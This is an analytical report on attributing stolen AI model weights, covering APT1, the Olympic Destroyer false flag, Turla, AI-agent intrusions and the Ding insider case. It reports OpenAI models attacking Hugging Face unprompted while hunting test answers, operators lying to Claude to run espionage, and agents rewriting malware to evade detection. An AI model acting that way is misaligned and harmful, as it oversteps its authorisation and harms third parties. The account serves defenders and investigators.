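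The turnover also affects the developer's own search. A thief who takes weeks to send out the weights may have to switch addresses partway, and the traffic records would then show several moderate flows to unrelated households.

The NCSC advises the organisations most at risk to track the relay networks as if they were hacking groups. Analysts can look for devices with the same certificates and use traffic records from internet providers to follow connections back towards the entry point. Finding the entry point is useful because the operator connects to it directly, much as APT1's operators connected to their hop points from Shanghai.

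### Code, habits, victims and language

Analysts extract malware from the copies of memory and disks made in the first days of the investigation and study how it works. Finding the same file in two intrusions proves little if anyone can download it. For example, APT1 used a publicly available relay tool called HTRAN, which Mandiant gives no weight by itself. Mandiant considers a custom program seen nowhere else much stronger evidence, though generally not enough alone. Groups also share custom tools. A programmer whom Mandiant calls "SuperHard" worked on two malware families that both APT1 and other groups used. New code that builds on unpublished source code is less likely to come from an imitator, because someone with only a captured copy of the malware would struggle to write it. But a thief who logs in with an engineer's stolen password and copies the weights with ordinary administrative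 tools may leave no malware.

Investigators reconstruct an intruder's working methods from logs of the commands typed and from scripts left behind. Broad methods hardly distinguish one intruder from another, since most steal passwords and compress what they take. Specific habits are more useful. One APT1 script packed stolen files into password-protected archives, split them into 200-megabyte pieces and then deleted itself. Another intruder returned weekly for four weeks to collect the past week's email. An imitator can copy such habits from a published report but will find it harder to keep them up under pressure.

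APT1's methods were already adequate for stealing a file the size of a frontier model. The group took 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from one organisation over ten months, more than three times the size of a trillion-parameter model. The average transfer rate was only about a quarter of a megabyte a second.

The choice of victims is hard to fake, because an imitator has to break into other organisations to create a pattern. Mandiant noted that 87% of APT1's victims had their headquarters in English-speaking countries, and that the group had targeted four of the seven industries that China's five-year plan named as strategic. The second finding is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the victims came from 20 industries and a list that long would overlap with many governments' plans. The choice of victim is even weaker evidence in a weight theft, because a single developer doesn't establish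 a pattern and almost every suspect has a reason to want its weights.

Language traces can be very easy to fake, since anyone can change a keyboard setting or plant a misspelling. In 1,849 of the observed logins (97%), APT1's operators had their computers set to the simplified Chinese characters used on the mainland, and their programs contained English such as "No Doubt to Hack You, Writed by UglyGorilla". Mandiant argued that an impostor would have had to keep up the pretense for years without a mistake, in places where victims were unlikely to look. This argument is reasonable for so many logins, but it would not work for one odd sentence in one program.

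Working hours are also weak evidence of where an intruder is based. Analysts plot the times at which the intruder typed commands or compiled programs, and look for a regular working day. A pattern that fits office hours in Beijing also fits Taipei, Singapore, Manila and Perth, which share its time zone. An intruder can shift the pattern by working nights or scheduling commands in advance. Breaks that coincide with one country's public holidays are stronger evidence, but analysts need a long intrusion to observe enough of them.

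Mandiant holds that the value of a trace depends largely on how likely it is to be unique. If analysts also take into account how easily somebody could fake or share it, a rough ranking for a weight theft looks like this:

| Evidence | Cost of faking or sharing it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Servers or domains that one intruder has controlled for a long time | High, since an imitator would have to take them over | Strong |
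| Custom malware seen in only one cluster | Moderate, since groups share tools and others can capture copies | Fairly strong |
| Detailed working habits | Moderate, and lower once somebody has published them | Moderate |
| Choice of victims | High | Weak for a single theft |
| Address of a rented server or relay | Low | Weak, and weaker with age |
| Language traces and working hours | Very low for one trace, high for years of them | Weak alone |

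The possibility of imitation can change the attribution more than any weakness in the clue itself. When Mandiant exposed APT1, it released more than 3,000 technical details, including domain names, addresses and malware fingerprints. These helped defenders but also gave anyone who wanted to pass for APT1 something to copy. Suppose State B wants State A to take the blame, so the probability of seeing the overlap if B was responsible is 0.5 instead of 0.1. Given the same clue, the probability that State A was responsible is then only about 0.72, and the probability for State B is 0.24.

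More evidence of the same kind adds little. A second, independent clue that B could imitate equally well would raise the probability that State A was responsible from 0.72 to 0.78, and passing 0.95 would take twelve such clues in all. Investigators who suspect a false flag (evidence planted to make another party look responsible) would do better to look for one clue that B could not have produced.

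### From APT1 to Unit 61398

In 2010 Mandiant said it could not tell how far the Chinese government was involved in such intrusions. But in its 2013 report, it used the evidence above to argue that a single group working from Shanghai, which it called APT1, was behind all these intrusions. It then identified APT1 with Unit 61398 because the two matched in mission, scale, skills and location. It concluded that either APT1 was the unit, or a secret organisation of Chinese speakers was running a huge espionage campaign "right outside of Unit 61398's gates".

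Some of the evidence concerned individual operators. The email address behind UglyGorilla's domain had also been used to open an account on a Chinese military forum in 2004, where the user asked a professor whether China had "cyber troops". The same email address appeared in a hacking website's leaked membership list, next to an IP address from APT1's Shanghai ranges. Another operator often used the password "2j3c1k". Mandiant read it as an abbreviation of 2nd Bureau, 3rd Division, 1st Section, and the 2nd Bureau was Unit 61398.

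The second step drew most of the criticism. Carr noted that many technology companies operated within eight miles of the unit, and that one address "across the river" from it was 33 kilometres away. The security company Thinkst (2013) worried that if the report set the standard for attribution, rival explanations of future attacks could all meet it. The Internet Governance Project's *China, the US and Cybersecurity* (2013) estimated that 20 to 30 people could have run an operation that Mandiant thought involved hundreds, but the paper still concluded that some part of the Chinese government had ordered or approved the spying. Thinkst had little doubt that China conducted such operations, and Carr had none. The critics mostly doubted that Mandiant had identified the right organisation or proved its case.

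### Checking the rival explanations

Carr's main complaint was about Mandiant's method. His earlier article, *Mandiant APT1 Report Has Critical Analytic Flaws*, argued that the firm should have used the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), a procedure devised by Richards Heuer of the CIA. Mandiant's executives later told him they had considered some alternatives, but they could not tell him what method they had used.

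In ACH, analysts list all the plausible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. For each piece of evidence, they ask whether it is consistent with each explanation. They then discard evidence that fits every explanation equally well, and rank the explanations by how little evidence contradicts them. Finally they check whether the ranking depends on one or two items that could be wrong, report on all the explanations, and list future events that would change their minds. Applied to four of Mandiant's findings, a small version might look like this:

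| Finding | Unit 61398 | Another agency or a contractor in Shanghai | Foreigners relaying through Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all logins came from Shanghai networks | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| 97% of logins used a simplified Chinese setting | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent, unless faked for two years |
| The group stole from 141 organisations but took no money | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
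| An operator's password seemed to name the 2nd Bureau | Consistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |

In the table, only the password distinguishes Unit 61398 from another agency or contractor in the same city, and Mandiant had to guess what the password meant. Mandiant offered two possibilities, that the intruder was the unit or that it was a secret organisation operating just outside the unit's gates. The intruder could also have been a contractor or another Chinese agency that was not secret or based near the unit.

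Little evidence supports the claim in Heuer's own chapter, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, that the procedure is "surprisingly effective" and "proven". A RAND study by Artner, Girven and Bruce, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, found that American intelligence agencies were increasingly using such techniques but did not systematically evaluate them.

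The most direct test of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) involved 50 British intelligence analysts, half of whom were trained in ACH and told to use it. Each read about a captured man who might belong to any of four invented tribes. They learned how large each tribe was, how common twelve traits were in it, and which traits the man had, which was enough to calculate the right probabilities with Bayes' theorem. The analysts who used ACH were off by 26 percentage points on average and the others by 21, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% with ACH and 154% without it.

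ACH did help the analysts recognise which traits were most informative, but this did not improve their estimates. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), who examined how the analysts had worked, explain that ACH can depart from Bayes' theorem when some explanations start out much more probable than others. In the invented theft, if State B is likely to imitate State A, the overlap is consistent with both, and ACH would discard it as useless for choosing between them. Discarding it is nearly right, but ACH would then score A and B equally, although A began with a probability of 0.5 and B with 0.2. ACH also considers the evidence one item at a time, which makes it easy to count a repeated clue twice.

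Two simple corrections worked better than analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The researchers adjusted each analyst's four probability estimates to add up to 100%, which cut the average error by 35%. Averaging the adjusted estimates of all 50 analysts increased the total reduction to 61%. An inquiry into a weight theft could ask several analysts for separate estimates before they discuss the case, then adjust and average them in the same way.

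One experiment with 50 people does not show that ACH is useless, and real evidence is messier than a table of tribal traits. Karvetski and Mandel (2023), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, point out that earlier tests used numerical evidence that participants could assume was perfectly accurate. Investigators still have a good reason to draw up an ACH table, because it shows readers which explanations they considered and lets readers object to a particular cell. Investigators should not be more confident merely because they used the method.

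### Why the names differ

Security companies give the same hackers different names. Mandiant calls one group APT29, while CrowdStrike calls it Cozy Bear and Microsoft calls it Midnight Blizzard. The Council on Foreign Relations' *PLA Unit 61398* lists Comment Crew, Comment Panda, TG-8223 and Byzantine Candor among the other names for APT1.

Security companies use different names for hacking groups partly because of branding, but also because they have different customers and so see different intrusions. Each company also sets its own threshold for attributing two intrusions to the same group. As a result, one company may track a single group where another tracks three, and two names that people use interchangeably may refer to sets of intrusions that only partly overlap. The MISP Project's *Threat Actor*, an open catalogue of these names, also warns that people regularly confuse a group with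 its first known operation.

If one company links the theft of a model to "Panda" and another links it to "Typhoon", officials have to find out whether both names refer to the same people. If they do, officials also have to check whether the companies used separate evidence, because otherwise the second match adds nothing to the first.

Analysts can link an intrusion to a cluster without knowing which organisation is behind it. Mandiant defines a hacking group by its people, but analysts rarely see those people and have to infer them from the traces they leave. Mandiant acknowledges that hackers move between groups, that several groups may hire the same private individual, and that two groups sometimes work together against one target. A cluster might correspond to a team inside an intelligence service, a contractor with several government clients, or two teams that share a toolmaker. In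 a report on a long espionage campaign against American companies, Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues at Google attribute the intrusions to one numbered cluster "and closely related" ones, without naming an organisation.

The Bayesian example ignored this problem by assuming that the earlier intrusions were State A's work. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they were State B's. The probability of the overlap then falls from 0.6 to 0.5 if State A stole the weights, and rises from 0.1 to 0.2 if State B did. As a result, the probability that State A was responsible falls from 0.90 to 0.82. Before analysts use an old attribution as evidence for a new one, they should find out what evidence supported the old one. If it was a similar overlap with a still older case, one early mistake could have spread to every attribution that followed.

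## False flags, borrowed tools and intrusions run by AI agents

An inquiry can also name the wrong party if the intruder planted false evidence or used another group's tools. Investigators uncovered one case of each in 2018 and 2019, and the checks they used would also work for a weight theft. Intrusions run by AI agents are harder to attribute because the habits visible in the logs may be those of a model that many other people use.

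### The forged fingerprint in Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, malware disabled computers at the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, shortly before the opening ceremony. Screens and Wi-Fi stopped working, and visitors could not print their tickets. Within days, different research teams had blamed Russia, China and North Korea, according to Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018).

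The evidence against North Korea came from the malware's file-wiping component. It overwrote files with zeroes in blocks of 4,096 bytes, as did a tool used by Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea. Kaspersky's analysts considered this a weak link and gave more weight to the program's "Rich header", a record that Microsoft's development tools write into the programs they build. It lists the tools used, their versions, and how many components each contributed. The header exactly matched one from Lazarus malware, and Kaspersky knew of no other file, malicious or harmless, that shared it.

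Kaspersky found the match on 13 February but did not announce it, because it seemed too good to be true. The motive and some of the methods also did not fit Lazarus. The analysts then compared the header with the program that contained it. The header described a program built with Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft product from the 1990s. But the program referred to a Windows file that did not exist then, and it began with code that only the 2010 version of Visual Studio produces. When the analysts built a nearly identical program with the 2010 version, its header was completely different. Kaspersky concluded on its research site, Securelist, that somebody had copied the header from Lazarus malware.

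A second copy of the malware, uploaded from France to a malware-scanning service a few hours after the attack, supported this conclusion because its header was genuine. It also lacked the first copy's 60-minute delay before shutdown. Kaspersky inferred that the attackers had built it in a hurry and forgotten to forge the header.

Mandiant argued in its APT1 report that an impostor would have had to leave false traces in places where victims were unlikely to look. The attackers behind the Olympic Destroyer malware left one in such a place, the Rich header, which Microsoft had never documented. Kaspersky knew of no one who had used this kind of evidence for attribution before. The forgery failed because the attackers changed the header without changing the rest of the program to match.

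Investigators of a weight theft can look for the same kind of contradiction. If a login record shows a foreign address, the network's traffic records should show a connection from that address at the same time. If a program appears to have been built on a computer with its language set to Chinese, its other build details should be consistent with that. The check is stronger when different systems keep the records, because a forger then has to break into all of them.

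Outsiders could also repeat Kaspersky's test, since the company published the digital fingerprints of both files. This mattered because Kaspersky is a Russian company, and many people suspected Russia of the attack.

Exposing the forgery removed the best evidence against North Korea but did not show who had planted it. Kaspersky left the question open. It noted that the attackers had used a commercial privacy service and a hosting company that Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group, had also used, but anyone with bitcoins could have bought both services. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018), published five days after the attack, did not name a culprit either. The company's analysts thought the malware's mix of unrelated code overlaps might itself be a false flag.

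In October 2020, American prosecutors charged six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, with the Olympic Destroyer attack and others. Two of them had developed parts of the malware, according to the US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020). The indictment, as summarised in Fry and Rebo's *Justice Department Charges Six Russian GRU Officers* (2020), also accuses the hackers of making malware that looked North Korean. British officials separately blamed the GRU with high confidence, according to Silicon UK's *US DoJ Charges Six Russian GRU Officers For Cyberattacks*. A court would still have to test the charges.

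The Department of Justice does not list Sofacy among the unit's names. If the charges are right, Kaspersky's commercial clues pointed to the right country but probably the wrong group.

### Turla and the Iranian tools

Turla, a group with suspected links to Russia's Federal Security Service, had obtained real Iranian tools, which made some of its attacks look Iranian. In October 2019, after a two-year investigation that Computer Weekly reported, Britain's NCSC and the US National Security Agency (NSA) described how Turla had obtained them.

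The two main tools, Neuron and Nautilus, let an intruder control a computer remotely. NCSC had published advisories about Turla's use of them in November 2017 and January 2018. NCSC's *Turla group exploits Iranian APT to expand coverage of victims* (2019) revised that account, judging the tools "very likely Iranian in origin". An analyst who had treated Neuron as a sign of Turla after the first advisories might therefore have made the opposite mistake and blamed Russia for Iranian intrusions.

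Turla also broke into the Iranian hackers' systems. It used one of their control panels to order infected computers to download Turla's tools. From other Iranian machines it took passwords, lists of current victims, the code needed to build tools such as Neuron, and recordings of the Iranian operators' keystrokes.

The agencies told the two groups apart by comparing who had connected to each infected computer and when. In some cases, the tool was installed from an address associated with Iranian hackers and later accessed from one associated with Turla. In others, all the connections the agencies saw came from Turla, and the victim's network already had Snake, one of Turla's own tools.

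Although this pattern could also have meant that the two groups were working together, the agencies concluded that the Iranians were almost certainly neither aware of what Turla was doing nor complicit in it. Turla had scanned more than 3,500 addresses in search of one Iranian back door, and a log recovered from a victim's network marked the hits "!!!MAY BE SHELL!!!". The scanning was a good reason to reject cooperation, because a partner could have asked for a list.

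Even a match with a group's own servers can mislead investigators, because another group may have taken them over, as Turla did with some of the Iranian group's servers. Turla had also read the Iranian operators' keystrokes, so it could have copied their habits more closely than an imitator working from published reports.

Suppose State A has hidden a back door in a developer's network, and State B finds it and uses it to copy the model weights. Investigators would find malware that State A wrote and installed, and possibly connections to servers that State A owns. They could correctly conclude that State A had broken in and still be wrong about who has the model. They would need to find out who was using the back door when the weights were copied, and where the copy went.

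A developer could not easily do this alone, because it sees only its own network. The British and American agencies compared many victims, a large share of them in the Middle East. The method also relies on older attributions, since the sequence of connections is informative only if somebody has already decided which addresses were Turla's and which were Iranian.

### The intruder that called its victim

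Hugging Face had very complete records of the AI-run attack on it in July 2026. It recovered the attacker's action log, which contained about 17,600 actions according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The company used AI models to reconstruct the sequence of events, list the passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) says this took hours instead of the usual days.

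The investigators first tried commercial frontier models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands. They then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The switch also kept the stolen passwords in the logs from leaving the company. Investigators of a weight theft would want such a model ready beforehand.

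Hugging Face could not name the attacker. It disclosed that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion from many short-lived computing environments, with control channels that moved between public services. It did not know which model had powered the agents, or whether it was an open-weight model or a jailbroken commercial one. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder, said the intruder had browsed cybersecurity datasets instead of looking for anything a human attacker could sell, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. But an intelligence service might be interested in those datasets too.

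The operator was OpenAI, whose models had attacked Hugging Face during an internal test without anyone telling them to. OpenAI did not know this at first either:

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9–13 | The models carry out the attack, reaching Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
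| 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to unexpected behaviour by its own models |
| 20 | The two companies discover that they are investigating the same incident |
| 21 | OpenAI publicly identifies its models as the attacker |

Stolen credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give access to a system, connected the two inquiries. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account that the models had used for storage. When they contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials cancelled, they learned that it had already replaced two of them in response to the intrusion into its own systems. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) calls this his favourite detail.

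The credentials alone did not prove that the incidents were the same, because the models had found some Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, where an unrelated intruder could have found them too. OpenAI's technical report says only that the match made a single incident possible. Hugging Face then reported that its investigation had found the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. Without OpenAI's own records, even the server's name would have been ambiguous, because OpenAI could have been another victim of the same attacker. Three days earlier, OpenAI had asked Hugging Face whether the breach affected OpenAI's data.

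The identification came about ten days after the intrusion, compared with 32 months between the attack on the Olympics and the charges. It was faster mainly because the operator investigated itself and called the victim, which a foreign intelligence service would have had no reason to do. Hugging Face had reported the incident to law enforcement, but without OpenAI's help the case might have stayed open for a long time.

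OpenAI could also explain the motive, which a victim can rarely learn from its logs. It had the models' instructions and records of their reasoning, and OpenAI (2026) concluded from the evidence that the models had been looking for the answers to a test of hacking ability. A company in this position has an interest in describing an attack as unintended, so outside checks are valuable. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike to validate its main findings and asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, to assess the models' behaviour.

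The case gives governments a new excuse. A state accused of stealing weights could admit that its computers received the file but say that an agent under test had acted on its own, which hardly anyone would have believed before July 2026. Investigators could check the claim only with the agent's instructions and run records, which the accused government would hold. They could still ask what the government did next, because a state that keeps and uses the weights has benefited from the theft even if it never ordered it.

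### What Anthropic could see

Ten months before the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic investigated an AI-run campaign as the provider of the model rather than as a victim. In mid-September 2025 it detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, of which the group got into a handful. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. In its summary, Anthropic attributed the campaign "with high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002.

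A provider can see things that no single victim can. Anthropic had the accounts, the operators' instructions, the commands Claude ran and the time of each request. Its records covered all the targets the group attacked through Claude, so it could map the campaign in ten days. It could also see how much time people spent supervising. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result.

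However, the operators' instructions were not reliable evidence of who they were or what they were doing. They had told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity companies and were testing defences. Anthropic could tell from the actions that this was false, but an operator who lies to the model about being a security tester could also lie about being Chinese.

Anthropic also acknowledged that it could see only the group's use of Claude. It had evidence that the group passed its access to other teams after collecting what it wanted, but did not identify those teams. Handing over access would fit either a large intelligence service or a criminal group that sells access.

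The published report did not explain why Anthropic blamed China. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, gave some reasons in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups. Its targets matched what Anthropic thought China's Ministry of State Security would want. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off, and seemed to stop during a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence he could not disclose.

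The infrastructure overlap could be strong evidence if it involved a server the earlier groups had long controlled, or nearly worthless if it involved an address in a shared relay network. Klein did not say which it was. The working hours add little evidence, and the holiday adds only slightly more because it was one pause in a short campaign.

Critics objected that outsiders could not check the attribution. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report had no indicators of compromise, which are details such as addresses and file fingerprints that let other organisations look for the same intruder. A consultant made the same complaint in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* and said the report did not give even a hint about the attribution. A commentary in SC Media noted that Anthropic had not described its method and that no government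 agency had publicly confirmed the finding, but it did not conclude that the attribution was wrong.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that defenders had nothing to work with, at least for those defenders, but a less satisfactory defence of a public accusation. Most readers had to take "high confidence" on trust, whereas anyone with the right files could test Kaspersky's claim about the forged header.

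Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could build something of their own. She suggested that they wanted to be seen, perhaps as a message to Washington. If she is right that the operators expected exposure, a false flag also becomes somewhat more plausible, because another party could have used Claude to get China blamed. But Claude may simply have been the best tool available, and the operators may have underestimated Anthropic's monitoring.

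Anthropic gave outsiders more to check in its next major case. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation called GTG-20006. The report names the group's malware and one operator's online handle, "JackPoterz", and refers to a Microsoft report on the same method of stealing data from hotel guests. Anthropic also words its attribution more carefully, calling it "consistent with public reporting" that links the operation to Midnight Blizzard, the Russian group also known as APT29. This is a modest claim, and if Anthropic relied on that reporting to reach its view, the two are not independent evidence.

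### How agents change the evidence

Agents make some familiar clues less useful and create new ones, but the new ones depend on where the model runs:

| Evidence | Person at the keyboard | Agent on a provider's service | Agent on an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style of commands | Personal, and may last for years | Largely the model's | Largely the model's |
| Working hours | Visible in the victim's logs | Visible to the provider, if people give regular instructions | Mostly hidden |
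| Technical skill | Narrows the list of suspects | Narrows it much less | Narrows it much less |
| Purpose | Usually a matter of inference | Partly visible in the instructions, which may contain lies | On the attacker's own machines |
| Account and payment details | Only for rented servers and domains | Held by the provider, though the account may be stolen | Held by a cloud company, if the attacker rents computers |

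Analysts who build an activity cluster from an intruder's habits assume that those habits belong to a person or a team. When a model chooses the commands, unrelated intruders using the same model and attack software may look like a single group. Anthropic reports that publicly available frameworks such as PentAGI now give anyone much of the tooling that GTG-1002 had to build for itself. Habits could still identify intruders who have written distinctive instructions or software around the model, but a victim sees little of either.

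Malware may also become less useful for matching intrusions. GTG-20006's agents checked whether security products could detect the group's tools, and rewrote any detected tool until it was no longer detected. Two victims of the same group might therefore find different files. Such an agent could presumably also rewrite malware to resemble another group's, which would make forgeries like the one in Olympic Destroyer easier to produce and perhaps more consistent.

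Working hours can help locate an operator only when people take part in the intrusion. Anthropic could observe GTG-1002's office hours because humans kept returning to start attacks and approve steps. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked through a weekend with no human directing them, so the timing of their actions did not indicate where their operator was.

The change that matters most for attributing a theft to a state may be that technical skill is no longer a dependable clue. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that sophistication had "stopped being a reliable signal" of who was behind an operation. It had seen a lone activist, criminals and a state espionage operator all sustain campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. The models that attacked Hugging Face used previously unknown flaws in its systems, although no state was involved. An investigator can therefore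 no longer assume that a thief who used several such flaws to reach a model's weights had a government's resources.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scores how dangerous each account was and counts how many techniques from the standard catalogue of attack techniques the account used. The typical account used 16. GTG-1002 got the maximum danger score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than some low-risk ones. Across all the accounts, technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the other parts of the danger score.

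The study measured how dangerous the accounts were rather than who ran them, so it does not directly show that state hackers and criminals have become indistinguishable. It also covers only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail. Still, an analyst with only a list of GTG-1002's techniques would have had little reason to single it out as a state operation.

Account records can partly replace the evidence investigators lose, provided they find out who was using the account. In one of Anthropic's criminal cases, an attacker stole a customer's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The name and payment details on the account would have led investigators to the customer, who was a victim. They would have to look for a change in how the key was used, and for the network addresses behind the requests that came after it.

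A victim also has to know which provider to ask. Hugging Face's experience suggests that a developer whose weights were stolen could find out by sending every major provider a list of the credentials the thief took and asking whether any appeared in an agent's commands during the attack. The list would have to contain only cancelled credentials, so that the developer didn't hand out working keys. A match would show which provider held the account, and that provider could then examine the instructions given to the agent. This would work only if providers kept such records long enough and were willing to search them.

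It would also fail if the thief ran an open-weight model on private machines. The law firm Mishcon de Reya makes a similar point about Anthropic's data in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, warning that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid its monitoring. A state planning to steal a frontier model has an especially strong reason to do so, because the developer it is robbing may also run the service that would record the attack. Once a state has stolen one capable model, it can run that model privately and use it for the next theft without leaving records with a provider.

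## Identifying an insider and whom the insider served

An employee who is allowed to read the weights can steal them without malware, a rented server or an AI agent, so many of the clues that identify outside intruders may not exist. Investigators have to find the insider, mostly from the developer's own records, and then show whom that person was working for, mostly from evidence outside the company. In the best-documented AI case, American prosecutors proved that the Google engineer Linwei Ding had stolen secrets, but a judge ruled that they had not proved he meant to benefit China's government.

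### Narrowing the circle

Investigators begin by listing everyone who could read the weights during the period when the theft could have happened. The list should include contractors, administrators who can give themselves access, and anyone who could use the keys of an automated account. They compare the list with the access, traffic and door records. Travel records and undisclosed outside jobs can narrow the list further.

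A short list makes every clue more useful. Suppose that the thief is certainly on the list, that everybody on it is equally likely to be guilty at first, and that investigators find a clue about one person that is a hundred times as likely if that person is the thief:

| People on the list | Probability before the clue | Probability after the clue |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 96% |
| 50 | 2% | 67% |
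| 500 | 0.2% | 17% |

A clue that almost identifies the thief when five people can read the weights will probably point to an innocent employee when 500 can. Developers usually limit access to prevent theft, but doing so also makes a theft easier to solve, because fewer innocent people could match the evidence.

The calculation fails if the thief is not on the list. An insider may lend someone a password or connect a device to the network without ever touching the weights. The access log would then point to a colleague or an automated account.

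### Outsiders who look like insiders

An intruder who logs in with an engineer's stolen password appears in the access log under the engineer's name. To tell the two apart, investigators check whether the session came from the engineer's device, whether somebody confirmed the login with a second factor such as a phone, and whether the engineer could have been at the place the login came from.

Google had a system for the last of these checks. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) against Ding, Google collected door-badge times, network addresses and login confirmations in one database. If an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account connected from another, the system was supposed to send the security team an "Impossible Location Signal".

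Such a mismatch would normally suggest that an outsider was using the account. But Ding was using his own account, and another employee scanned his badge at his office in California on three days in December 2023, while Ding was in China. Google didn't notice the mismatch at the time and discovered the badge scans only when its investigators watched recordings from the entrance camera, according to The Wire China's account of the trial.

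When investigators find that someone helped a thief, they still have to find out what the helper knew. Ding's intern looked like an accomplice because she scanned his badge at Google while he was in China. She told the court that Ding had not said he was going there to raise money for a company, and that colleagues often scanned each other's badges after Google began requiring staff to return to the office.

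A guilty employee can also claim that a hacker used their account. Investigators can answer that claim by looking for activity around the theft that only the account's owner would have reason to do. Ding's work laptop contained years of his personal notes and a draft of his application to a Chinese start-up programme, which made it hard to argue that someone else had been using it.

### Suspecting staff by nationality

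Even when investigators suspect a particular country, an employee's birth there is weak evidence that they are the thief. Suppose that one of the 200 people who can read a developer's weights stole them, and that 60 of the 200 were born in State A. Suppose also, generously, that each of these 60 is twice as likely to be the thief as each of the others. The probability of guilt is then about 0.8% for each person born in State A and 0.4% for everybody else.

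Nationality can also mislead investigators. The U.S. Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) describes the case of Peter Williams, an Australian whom a search for Russian-born employees would have missed. He worked for an American defence contractor and, between 2022 and 2025, stole eight exploits, which are techniques for breaking into software through unfixed flaws. The exploits went to a Russian broker that advertises to customers including the Russian government.

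American prosecutors have a poor record of identifying insiders who work for foreign states. BC Law Magazine described a surge in cases against Chinese Americans after the Obama administration made intellectual property theft a priority in 2013. Prosecutors dropped the charges against one defendant, the government hydrologist Sherry Chen, before trial. The first Trump administration then started the China Initiative, a programme of prosecutions whose defendants included many academics of Chinese origin. Most of those prosecutions failed, according to The Wire China, and the Biden administration ended the programme in 2022.

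One of the academics was Anming Hu, a professor in Tennessee whom prosecutors accused of hiding ties to a Chinese university, not of stealing anything. A judge acquitted him in 2021. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2021) accepted that trade secret theft was a serious threat but wrote that Hu's case suggested the Justice Department might be taking the wrong approach to it.

In April 2025 the judge in Ding's case, Vince Chhabria, said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought it if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He still let the charges go ahead, and after the trial he rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, Law360 reports.

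Foreign intelligence services approach emigrants and people with family abroad, so a developer has reason to warn such employees and make it easy for them to report an approach, but they are less likely to report one if they expect to become suspects. A company that Ding had hidden from his employer exposed him, and an undisclosed company is a good reason to investigate an employee of any nationality.

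### How Ding copied Google's secrets

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. He took secrets about the design of Google's AI chips, the hardware around them and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The secrets did not include model weights.

From May 2022 to the spring of 2023, Ding copied text and screenshots from internal documents into the Notes app on his work laptop. He converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He moved 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, and prosecutors said 105 of them contained trade secrets.

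Google's monitoring missed this for more than a year. A member of its security team testified that pasting the text into new notes removed details the monitoring software relied on, such as a document's author and original folder. The volume of records also made detection harder. The software that tracked uploads and downloads recorded six million events a day, so a filter that wrongly flagged one event in 100,000 would still have raised 60 false alarms daily.

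Meanwhile Ding was looking for work in China. In June 2022, a Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered to make him its chief technology officer. He left Rongshu in April 2023 and set up his own company, Zhisuan, which planned to build software for AI supercomputers. He did not tell Google about either company. In November he presented Zhisuan at an investors' event in Beijing run by MiraclePlus, a start-up programme, and proposed on a slide to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform.

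In early December, Google noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files to another personal account, and an investigator called him on 8 December. Ding said he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case. Google didn't search his past uploads, which would have contradicted the statement, until the end of the month, after someone outside the company told it about the presentation in Beijing.

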